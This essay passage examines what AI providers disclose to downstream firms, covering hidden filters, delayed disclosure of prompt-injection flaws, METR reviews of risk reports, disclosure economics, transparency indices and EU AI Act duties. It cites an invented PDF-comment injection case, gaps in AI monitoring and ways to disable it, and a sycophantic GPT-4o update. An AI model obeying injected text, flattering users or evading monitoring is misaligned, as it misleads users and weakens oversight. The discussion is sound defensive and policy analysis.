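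That choice could greatly change the result. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18 per cent, the second highest of any model. When refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56 per cent, which put Fable 5 in 94th place. Both scores are correct, but the higher one applies only to customers that had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

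On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the filters interrupted about 35 per cent of tasks, some halfway through. The pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 per cent on those diverted to Opus 4.8. The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests because Anthropic's new retention rule would have exposed its secret questions.

These testers at least had logs and refusals to work from, but the hidden limits would have produced neither. A tester who asked Fable 5 about training infrastructure would have recorded the weakened answers as the model's real ability, and an AI company choosing between providers might have relied on that score.

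A provider can prevent most of this confusion by including a machine-readable field in each response to name the model that produced it. Anthropic does this for API customers who turn on its automatic fallback. The field would reveal nothing about how the filter made its decision.

### What computer security learned about obscurity

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. Security engineers now use "security by obscurity" as a criticism of any system that depends mainly on attackers not knowing how it works.

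Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder if the company has already built the best defences it can. But the company may come to rely on secrecy and neglect those defences. Secrecy also keeps out honest researchers who might have found the flaws first. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) adds that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the published attack, so another attacker can still discover the flaw even if nobody publishes the attack.

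Companies used to threaten researchers who reported flaws, and some still do, but many now pay for such reports. Most security specialists came to favour graded disclosure, in which a researcher tells the company privately and publishes after a delay. Hall and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the early part of this history, because their terms often discourage testing that would reveal flaws, and some developers have told researchers to redact their findings.

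A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may contain private or copyrighted text that a company cannot simply publish. Developers also train and evaluate models with numerical scores, and people can exploit a score once they know exactly how it works. A tester may therefore need to keep some test cases secret even when it publishes its method and results.

Kerckhoffs's principle also applies less well to a filter than to a cipher. Everything about a cipher can be public except a short key, which its owner can replace in seconds. A filter has no such key, so if an attacker learns how it decides what to block, the provider may have to retrain it. That is a reason to keep the filter's rules secret while the filter is in use, but a provider that follows the principle would still assume that attackers will eventually work them out.

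### Fixes that reach everyone, and flaws that have no fix

A software company that publishes a security fix often reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions. Customers who have not installed the fix are then in more danger than before. The provider of a hosted model can fix its own service for every customer at once, without their having to do anything. Publishing an account of the flaw afterwards puts few customers at risk, so the case for secrecy is weaker than it is for ordinary software.

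However, a fix can reach cloud hosts later than the provider's own API, as Anthropic's repair of Sonnet 4 did in 2025. Customers who pinned an older snapshot may not get a fix that exists only in a newer model. Attacks also often work on several models, so other providers may have the same weakness. The provider should therefore wait to disclose a weakness until the fix has reached every host and other affected companies have had time to respond, but it doesn't need to wait for customers to install anything.

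The comparison with software is less reassuring for flaws that have no complete fix, such as prompt injection. If providers disclosed these flaws only after fixing them completely, customers would never hear about them.

The history of anonymised data suggests a better approach. Companies once believed they could safely publish a dataset once they had removed the names. Hall and colleagues describe how researchers then identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released. No method of anonymisation was perfect, so there was no general fix to wait for. Publishing the findings still helped, because organisations became more careful about what they released. The contract-review company could respond similarly to prompt injection by limiting what its assistant may do, and it would not need to know the wording of an attack to set those limits.

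### Tiered disclosure and delayed publication

Delayed publication adds a timetable to tiered disclosure, so that more people see a detail as the danger falls. The two work together in the following invented example:

1. On 1 March a researcher tells a provider that comments hidden in PDF files can make its model describe every contract clause as standard.
2. On 3 March the provider confirms the flaw and warns business customers about PDF comments. It leaves out the wording of the attack. The contract-review company removes comments from incoming files that afternoon.
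3. On 15 March the provider adds a filter to its own API. By 29 March every cloud host has it too.
4. On 30 April the provider publishes an account of the flaw, with the success rates before and after the fix. It still withholds the exact wording if small variations continue to work.

A warning sent to thousands of customers will not stay secret for long, and one of those customers may be an attacker. The provider should write it assuming it will leak. Sending it to customers directly is still worthwhile, because they are more likely to see it in time.

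Confidential disclosure can also favour large customers, which can negotiate private briefings. A provider willing to tell one business customer that a type of file is unsafe has little reason not to tell the others. The provider's terms should also let these customers warn their own clients, since the law firm's associates choose which files to upload.

A delay in publication should end on a set date or at a specific event, such as the last host receiving the fix. Otherwise, a provider can extend it indefinitely by saying it is still investigating. If the weakness has no complete fix, only a set date works. The provider can then publish the attack's success rate and its own advice, even if it never publishes the attack itself.

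### What the public version of a risk report can leave out

An outside reviewer can read material withheld from the public and report whether it matters. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers read the internal version of the report.

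Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause such harm. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have judged the overall risk correctly but trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) that its monitoring did not cover every use of its AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This motive was reasonable, because a future model could otherwise learn from its training text how to escape monitoring, a problem that ordinary software companies have never had.

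Jurkovic and colleagues corrected the public impression without publishing the examples. A provider can do the same by stating how much a conclusion depends on evidence it has withheld. For example, "the removed examples make our monitoring look worse" is much more useful to a reader than "we have removed four examples".

The terms of such a review affect how much readers can learn from it. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if a provider can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones the provider can tolerate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had better terms. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the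 redacted material.

Reviewers who see private evidence sometimes conclude that secrecy is justified. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) also used non-public material to review a later Anthropic report, from February 2026, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) drew on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, except where noted, it leaves out nothing important to its conclusions.

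In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that private review is enough. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so a reviewer has no accepted standard to check a company's claims against. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot develop one. This is a serious objection when the reviewer has to judge whether a risk is "low". It matters less for narrow factual questions that a competent auditor can answer yes or no, such as whether a filter covers API requests or whether the tested snapshot is the one on sale.

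METR's reviews concern catastrophic risks, not contract review, but a similar arrangement could help the ten-person company. An auditor could read a provider's full prompt injection results and publish a short statement on whether the system card fairly describes the risk to API customers. The company could send that statement to the law firm, and neither firm would need to see the attacks themselves.

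### Who should learn what, and when

The table applies these arguments to the information that downstream developers and their clients need.

| Information | Audience | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of model changes, snapshot names and hosts affected | Public | Before a planned change; as soon as possible after an urgent one |
| Storage periods, who may read the text, and use in training | Public | Early enough for customers to warn their own clients |
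| The existence and broad subject of a filter or limit | Public | When it takes effect |
| Notice that a filter or another model affected an answer | The customer that sent the request | With the answer |
| A filter's exact rules and thresholds | Auditors and regulators | During a review, while the filter is in use |
| Success rates for attacks on a named snapshot | Public | At release and after major changes |
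| An unfixed weakness: the type of input, the effect and how to reduce the risk | Business customers, who may tell their clients | As soon as the provider confirms it |
| The exact wording of a working attack | The provider, other affected providers and a coordinator | At once; public after the fix reaches every host, unless variations still work |
| A breach that may affect customers | Affected customers, then the public | A first warning within days; a full account after repairs |
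| Specific gaps in monitoring | Auditors and regulators; the public learns how much they weaken the conclusion | With each risk report |
| Training methods and the software that serves the model | Auditors, when a safety or quality claim depends on them | During a review |
| The model's weights | Auditors, only for tests that need them, on the provider's own machines | During a review |

Most of what the contract-review company needs is in the rows marked "public" or comes with each answer. Providers have the best case for keeping the details in the auditor rows secret, and the company could do little with them anyway. The row on unfixed weaknesses is the hardest to apply, because attackers could also use a warning specific enough for customers to act on. For hidden text in PDFs, the provider should probably send the warning, since attackers already know to try documents and the company can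 start removing the text the same day. A short delay while the provider prepared a fix would be easier to justify if customers could do nothing to protect themselves.

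## What competition and contracts deliver without a mandate

Buyers would not need a disclosure law if providers had strong enough commercial reasons to disclose. A provider with a reliable model wants customers to know that it is reliable, and customers can be suspicious of rivals that stay silent. Large customers can also demand information in their contracts. The ten-person contract-review company benefits less from competition and contracts, because it cannot check most claims and has little power to negotiate.

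### Why silence should expose weak providers

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot lie. Buyers assume that anything he leaves out is bad, so he does best by revealing everything. Milgrom noted that the economist Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

Suppose five providers sell models worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to a buyer. Each provider knows what its model is worth and can prove it for free. If a provider does not disclose its model's value, the buyer pays it the average value of all the undisclosed models.

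| Providers still silent | Price for a silent provider | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Only the worst provider stays silent, and its silence reveals exactly what its model is worth. Economists call this process unravelling.

Now suppose disclosure costs 12. If everyone starts out silent, the best provider gains by disclosing, because it keeps 38 instead of 30. The average of the rest falls to 25, so the provider worth 40 discloses too and keeps 28. The remaining three stay silent and are paid their average of 20, because even the provider worth 30 would keep only 18 if it disclosed. That provider is underpaid, while the provider worth 10 gets twice what its model is worth.

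Buyers' expectations can change this result. If buyers expected the provider worth 30 to disclose, it would get only 15 by staying silent, so it would disclose and keep 18. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) discusses the possibility of several stable outcomes in a more general model. An industry could therefore move to fuller disclosure without a law if buyers came to expect it, though no single small buyer can change what the market expects.

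Silence also reveals less when a provider may not know the answer. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this case to work by Dye in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free again, but each provider has an even chance of having tested its model, and untested models are worth 30 on average. Providers that know their models are worth 10 or 20 can now stay silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from providers that haven't tested, and buyers pay every silent provider about 26. OpenAI was in a similar position before the GPT-4o update in April 2025, when it had no test for sycophancy. A customer who saw no sycophancy score could not have known whether OpenAI had a bad result or no result.

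### What buyers can check and what they notice

Milgrom's result also requires claims that buyers can check. A provider can show that it retired a model on the promised date, but it will have a much harder time proving that it deleted a contract or that the model it serves is the one it tested. If an honest provider and a careless one can make the same claim, a buyer has little reason to pay more to a provider that makes it.

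Buyers must also notice when a provider has not disclosed something. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. When asked about the AI tool they used, 121 of the 400 could not say whether independent audits were available, and 97 could not say whether there was public documentation. People who did not know whether these existed could hardly have penalised a provider for lacking them.

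Even buyers who know that a seller has withheld something may not be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could reveal or withhold private information and another had to guess it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers underestimated how bad the withheld news was unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information had predicted this fairly accurately.

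The contract-review company gets little feedback of this kind, because it chooses a model perhaps once or twice a year and may never learn that a provider withheld a poor test result. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concluded that policymakers should help customers interpret a company's silence. A standard disclosure form would help, because an empty box would show buyers that information was missing even if they didn't know what to look for.

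Long documents create a different problem because buyers may read only part of them. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a provider has 20 security results and the buyer will read three, the provider shows its best three. A careful buyer would assume the other 17 are no better than the worst of those three. But a buyer who reads only the summary of a 300-page system card may not think about the other results.

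### What the Transparency Index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives some evidence of what companies disclose when the law requires little. It scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and AI21 Labs scored 66, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

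The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that also run consumer apps averaged about 30. This supports the market theory, since a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and has reason to ask harder questions. However, Amazon, one of those four, scored only 39. One company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers.

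Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell to many businesses as well as consumers, yet they scored 46, 41 and 35, clustered with Amazon and Meta in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If customers choose among these companies mainly by their models' ability and price, none has much reason to disclose far more than the others.

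The 17-point fall probably exaggerates the decline. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. The researchers also made some questions stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by saying that its model could generate text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Four companies were scored for the first time and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

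Companies were also less willing to help. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to write their own reports, down from 74 per cent the year before. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic. These scored about half as much on average as the companies' own, partly because a company can supply facts that outsiders cannot find.

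Some companies clearly disclosed less. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers when it released a new version of its Titan models and give them time to migrate. In 2025 it told the researchers that it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models, though its Bedrock service labels each model with its life-cycle stage. A customer who relied on the earlier statement would have found no equivalent for Nova.

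The total score mixes questions that matter to the contract-review company with many that don't. The table gives the percentage of points that five companies earned in four areas.

| Company | Total score | Releases and updates | Safeguards and guidance for developers | Monitoring and incidents | Sources of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 75% | 100% | 57% | 25% |
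| Google | 41 | 88% | 100% | 43% | 33% |
| Amazon | 39 | 75% | 100% | 57% | 17% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 63% | 100% | 71% | 8% |

Commercial incentives could explain this pattern, since guidance for developers helps sell an API, while details of training data could help a rival or a copyright lawyer. The market therefore serves downstream developers better than the headline average indicates.

But a point often shows only that a company has published something. All 13 companies earned the point for a changelog, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, did not disclose a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Abraham and Bucknall, who looked more closely at updates, found that most of the nine providers they studied did not document changes in behaviour by version.

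Disclosure of risks and data handling was weaker. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results at launch. OpenAI's privacy policy explained whether and how a deletion request would remove a user's data from the training set, but the policies of several other companies, including Amazon and Google, did not. Anthropic's left unclear how such a request would affect models still in training or planned. Contract terms that exclude a business customer's text from training avoid much of this problem if the exclusion covers every product the customer uses.

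*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* appeared in a journal in 2026, but Stanford had not published a 2026 edition by early December. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) provides more recent evidence. It applied 24 of the index's questions to 41 releases or groups of models and compared successive releases within ten model families. Disclosure about training fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. Two versions of OLMo, an open-source model, had the same total score because the newer one gained three points and lost three others.

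Islam and Zaman studied only models with downloadable weights, and they looked at training rather than updates to a hosted service. But their results show that a developer that discloses information about one model may not disclose similar information about the next. If the contract-review company relies on a test result or retention statement, it should ask the provider to commit to publishing the same information for later versions.

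### What each contract term reveals

A contract can require a provider to report certain facts. The promises a provider is willing to make can also reveal what it believes about its service. Suppose two providers consider paying each customer $1,000 for every month with a serious fault. One expects a fault in 1 per cent of months and the other in 10 per cent, so the promise would cost the first an average of $10 per customer each month and the second $100. The more reliable provider can therefore offer the promise at a lower price.

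| Contract term | What the customer can learn | What it commonly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Change notice | When the provider will retire or replace a model | Changes to filters, routing and system prompts |
| Audit rights | Whether the provider's controls work as described | How well the model does the customer's task |
| Service levels | How reliably the API responds | Whether the answers are correct |
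| Incident notice | Whether a breach affected the customer's data | Faults in quality, and early warnings from subcontractors |
| Liability cap | How much of a loss the provider will bear | How likely the loss is |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish notice terms that are most specific about retiring models. Their notice periods do not protect a customer when a provider revises a filter without changing the model's name. A more useful clause would require notice of any planned change that could affect answers, and a dated explanation after any urgent change.

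Service-level agreements usually set targets for availability. A promise of 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. When Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, customers still got answers, so an ordinary availability target would not have caught the fault. A target for correct answers might have, but it is harder to agree on than one for uptime.

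A customer could negotiate a quality clause based on its own tests. It might rerun 200 old contracts through the model every month and have the right to leave without penalty if accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent. The provider would fairly object that the result also depended on the customer's prompts, so the two sides could keep the prompts fixed during the test. The provider would accept a right to leave more readily than an obligation to pay damages.

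Audit clauses also vary in strength. The right to read an accounting firm's report is much weaker than the right to send in an auditor to investigate the customer's own questions. Such an auditor could check whether the provider had deleted old prompts or whether the tested snapshot was the one in service. Providers can reasonably resist visits from thousands of customers, but those customers could share one auditor and one report.

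Incident clauses need to state clearly when the notice period starts. If a provider promises notice within 48 hours of "confirming" a breach, the customer may hear nothing during weeks of investigation. The clause could instead require preliminary notice when the provider reasonably suspects that the customer's data is involved. It could also cover quality faults, requiring a provider that confirms a fault like the one in August 2025 to tell customers which dates and models to check.

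Suppliers of standard online services commonly cap their liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If the contract-review company spends $2,000 a month on the API, the cap would be $24,000. If a fault hid an unlimited-liability clause and the law firm's client lost $3 million, the provider would pay at most 1 per cent of that loss. The cap also makes the provider's promises less informative, because a careless provider can make the same promises as a careful one at little extra expense.

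Every company in the Transparency Index publishes its terms of use. The researchers point out that these terms help a developer defend itself in court, because they set out how liability passes between the developer, its customers and their users. This may help explain why terms of use are much more widely available than test results.

### What a bank, a government and a small firm can obtain

A bank that plans to spend millions can ask for its own notice period, a named security contact and a private briefing on test results. European financial rules strengthen its position by requiring banks to obtain audit rights from technology suppliers that support critical functions. A provider that wants to serve banks has to accept some version of these terms.

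Large customers can also improve the service for others. After large customers objected to Anthropic's data retention rule, the company designed a system that lets customers store the data themselves. But other customers do not always benefit. Google Cloud, for example, exempts customers with a Master Agreement from prompt logging by default. Scores based on public documents may underestimate what a bank knows, and they give little indication of whether small customers have the same information.

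Governments can set conditions for a whole group of public buyers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for Germany's public sector, scores models on their documentation as well as their abilities. It scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act, and the average was 26.9 out of 42 points. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers set out to comply with the Act, came first with 38. One example is not enough to establish that the Act caused better documentation, but a public buyer could use such scores to reject poorly documented models without negotiating with each provider.

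Even a powerful buyer may be unable to settle its concerns by contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude, and a divided federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

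The dispute concerned military power and the supplier's own limits on use, so it is a poor guide to ordinary contracts. But it shows that a court can treat a supplier's continuing control over a model as a risk to the buyer, even if the model works well on the day of purchase. The contract-review company faces a commercial version of this risk whenever a provider can change the service after the company tests it.

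The ten-person company usually has to accept standard terms. It can still choose a provider with longer notice periods, pin a model snapshot, and buy through a host with better data terms. It can also email the provider a question, but it has little leverage if the reply is a link to the public documentation. Switching takes time because the company has to rewrite its prompts and test the new model, and other providers may not answer the question either.

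Small firms could negotiate together through a trade association or a cloud marketplace. Fifty companies that each spend $24,000 a year bring a provider $1.2 million in annual sales. They could request one set of notices and pay jointly for an audit. But they would have to agree on what they need, and a company outside the group could benefit from any answer made public without sharing the cost.

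### An unanswered question reaches the law firm

The law firm sends the contract-review company a security questionnaire with questions that perhaps only the provider can answer. If the provider hasn't answered them, the company can give the law firm only a partial answer.

| The law firm asks | An honest answer from the company |
|---|---|
| Will you warn us before the AI model changes? | Yes, before we change snapshots. The provider may change its filters without telling us. |
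| Has anyone tested this exact model against hidden instructions? | The provider published results under a similar name. We cannot confirm that they apply to our snapshot. |
| Does the provider delete our documents? | Its terms say that it does, with exceptions that we have listed. We cannot check this ourselves. |
| How soon will we hear about a breach? | Within one day of our learning about it. The provider has given us no fixed deadline. |

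A partner who receives these answers may prefer a competitor that ticks "yes" to all four questions, even if that competitor uses the same model under the same terms and knows no more about the provider. The competitor may have misunderstood the questions or decided to risk a false answer. The honest company then loses a sale because it described the risk accurately.

The law firm can reduce this problem by adding "not known" to the form and asking for a source for every "yes". If three bidders use the same provider and only one says it receives notice of filter changes, the firm should ask to see the clause. If no bidder can get an answer, the firm will know that choosing another contract-review company could solve the problem only if that company used a different provider.

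A company that builds on a model can also promise its customers more than the provider has promised it. To win the sale, the ten-person company might agree to report incidents within a day and accept $1 million of liability. If the provider sets no fixed deadline for reporting incidents and caps its own liability at $24,000, the company has taken on a risk it cannot control or pass on. It might buy insurance, but the insurer would probably want to know how often the provider's service changes.

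When a provider leaves a question unanswered, its customers also duplicate each other's work. If 5,000 companies each spend two hours trying to find out whether a safeguard covers API requests, they spend 10,000 hours on a question the provider might answer publicly in one afternoon. But the provider doesn't pay for those searches, so it may not consider the time it could save its customers.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

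Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that most people don't read the documents. In the survey of AI users and builders, only 29 per cent of ordinary users knew of or had used system cards. Those who knew of them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100. A law that only made system cards longer would probably do little for an associate at the law firm.

Professional buyers are a better audience for disclosure. In the same survey, 73 per cent of AI builders knew of or had used system cards, and those who knew of them rated their usefulness at 80. Asked to pick the three most useful kinds of information, 56 per cent of builders included at least one item about governance, such as audits, training data or privacy, when judging a chatbot's answer, and 77 per cent did when choosing a model for a product. This suggests that disclosure is more useful when it reaches people who are making a purchase.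 It does not prove that builders would read such material at work, because they came mainly from an online research platform and answered questions about imaginary situations.

A few readers can also act on behalf of many others. The people who found the passage about Claude Fable 5's hidden limits in its long system card created enough pressure to change the policy without most customers having to read it. This works best for surprising policies that attract public attention. A routine filter change needs a notice that software can match to the model a customer uses.

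Companies may also comply with the wording of a rule while disclosing very little. In the 2025 index, almost every IBM disclosure followed the format of the researchers' examples. Anthropic's reports used the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 questions. A legal duty could produce similar stock answers, especially if it required only a "summary" or a "changelog".

The index's researchers found that as the instructions became more specific, company reports became longer and more standardised, and answered each question more directly. Abraham and Bucknall's field for the exact snapshot tested is similarly hard to fill with a vague statement. A regulator or auditor still has to check that the snapshot name is correct.

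Disclosure also costs money, and a fixed cost is harder on small providers. A rule that costs every provider $200,000 a year would take 20% of revenue from a start-up earning $1 million, but only 0.002% from a company earning $10 billion. The rule might then protect the largest companies from competition. One company declined to take part in the Transparency Index because its team was too busy. However, Writer and AI21 Labs showed that smaller developers can disclose much more than their larger rivals.

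In the earlier example of five providers, a mandate can waste money. When disclosure costs each provider 12, two disclose voluntarily, at a total cost of 24. A law forcing all five to disclose would raise the total to 60. Buyers would then pay each provider a price that matched its model's value, but the models would still be worth 30 on average. The extra 36 would be wasted unless the information led buyers to choose a better model, use a model more safely or persuade a provider to improve it.

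This objection is strong for facts that customers cannot use, such as a developer's organisation chart, but weak for update notices, because the contract-review company can respond to one by retesting its product or continuing to use the older snapshot. A rule could also start with the largest providers and exempt new ones until their business reached a certain size. The ten-person company would then receive the information without producing the same reports itself.

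Researchers can get companies to disclose some of this information without a law by asking for it systematically. In 2024 the index's researchers asked companies to report on all 100 indicators, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of them. The 2025 edition also prompted new statements about how companies protect their models' weights from theft. An earlier study had found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the US government to protect their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures.

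These gains depend on companies continuing to answer, and the share that agreed to write reports fell by more than half in a year. A large customer can refuse to buy without answers, but the researchers and the ten-person company can only ask. The case for compulsory disclosure is strongest where a fact costs little to report, helps customers make a specific decision, and is still unavailable to small customers who ask for it.

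## What law and standards require providers to tell downstream firms

The EU's AI Act already requires companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe to tell the firms that build on those models what the models are for and how to connect to them. It requires little disclosure about updates, security tests or the handling of customers' data. American laws mostly require disclosure to the public or to regulators, and the rules for banks, health software and cybersecurity each cover only part of the market.

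### What Article 53 gives the contract-review company

The Act calls the ten-person company a "downstream provider", because it sells its own AI system built on someone else's model, and calls the law firm a "deployer". Article 53(1)(b), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the model's developer to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to downstream firms. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and help them meet their own duties under the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents.

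| Item in Annex XII | What the contract-review company learns |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the systems the model can go into | Whether the provider expects people to use it for legal work |
| Acceptable use policies | Which uses could cost the company its account |
| Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is and where to buy it |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software | Whether it can search the law firm's library |
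| Versions of relevant software | Which software kit to install |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Little of practical use |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether it can read scanned pages |
| Licence | The terms of use |
| Technical means of integration | How to connect the assistant to the model |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether a 300-page agreement fits |
| Type, origin and curation of the training, testing and validation data | Roughly what kinds of text the model learned from |

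The company could probably already find most of this on the provider's website. The list does not include test results, attack success rates, storage periods or advance notice of changes.

Annex XII is only a minimum, and the general duty to explain a model's limitations is wider. If hidden instructions often succeed against a model, that is surely a limitation a firm building an email assistant needs to understand. The Act doesn't say how much detail a "good understanding" requires, so a provider could argue that a general warning about prompt injection is enough.

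The duty to keep documentation up to date also does not ensure that downstream firms learn of every change. If a provider edits a system prompt to make answers shorter, none of the eleven items changes, so the provider has nothing to correct. If the provider instead points an alias at a new model, it has to document the new model, but Article 53 does not require it to send anyone a notice.

Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no test for what qualifies, so the provider decides first and a customer who disagrees has to challenge that decision. A claim of confidentiality is reasonable for a filter's thresholds but weak for the date of an update.

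### The Code of Practice and its 14-day limit

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, fills in some of the details. Its documentation form marks who should receive each item. Companies that sign the Code offer downstream developers the items marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, must request its items and explain why it needs them.

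| Item in the form | Downstream developer | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and its public versions | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity, where available | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion | A figure |
| Whether the training data included user data | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected its data | No | Yes |
| How it looked for unsuitable data, including unlawfully processed personal data | No | Yes |
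| The main training steps and the reasons for them | No | Yes |

The box for user data is useful for privacy because it shows whether the provider trained this model on text from users, but it doesn't identify those users or rule out later training on the law firm's contracts.

There seems to be less reason to withhold the evidence of authenticity from developers, which can be as simple as a content hash. For a hosted service, however, the form accepts the service's web address, which does not show which model is running there. Even the AI Office may therefore not receive a real chain of custody.

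The company can also ask for information that is not on the form. Signatories promise to supply it if a downstream developer needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. They must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request, except in exceptional circumstances.

This would help with only part of the law firm's security questionnaire. The company could make a good case for an answer about hidden instructions, because how often they succeed is a limitation of the model. Its claim to advance warning of filter changes is weaker, since the Code covers information about a model, not notice of future decisions. The provider could also argue that storage periods and breach notices concern its service rather than the model's capabilities.

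Even a full answer might not reach the law firm, because the Code obliges recipients to respect the confidentiality of what they receive from the form. It encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but doesn't require them to. Signatories must also update their documentation when they release a new version of the same model and keep the old copies until ten years after the model went on sale, but the Code doesn't expressly entitle a developer to see those copies.

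The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has not accepted the 14-day limit. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. DeepSeek and AI21 are not on the list. Five of the nine providers in the Silent Updates Scorecard have therefore accepted the limit. The other four must still obey Article 53 if they sell models in the EU, but can choose another way to show that they comply.

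### What goes only to the AI Office

The Act sets stricter duties for providers of models that could pose "systemic risks", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations could pose them. Under Article 55, these providers must test their models against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They send the results mainly to the AI Office.

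Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases such a model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It must update the report if it has reason to think a change has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before customers get the new version. Each updated report includes a changelog with a version number, a date and an explanation, and normally goes to the AI Office within five business days.

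This is close to the record that downstream developers lack, but it tracks changes in severe risks and would miss many changes in quality. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. Further training had changed the model's tendencies, which the Code gives as an example of a reason to update a report. But the Code would have required a revised report only if OpenAI believed the change undermined its case on systemic risk, and at the time OpenAI thought the update was too small to announce.

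The threshold for reporting incidents is similarly high. Signatories have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They would probably not have to report garbled answers like those Anthropic's servers produced in August 2025, or a contract review that missed a clause and cost the client money.

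The Code requires signatories to make it easier for downstream firms to report incidents, but it doesn't require them to warn those firms about incidents that happened to other customers.

Under the Code, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require them to send developers the changelog, even with such details removed.

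### Enforcement since August 2026

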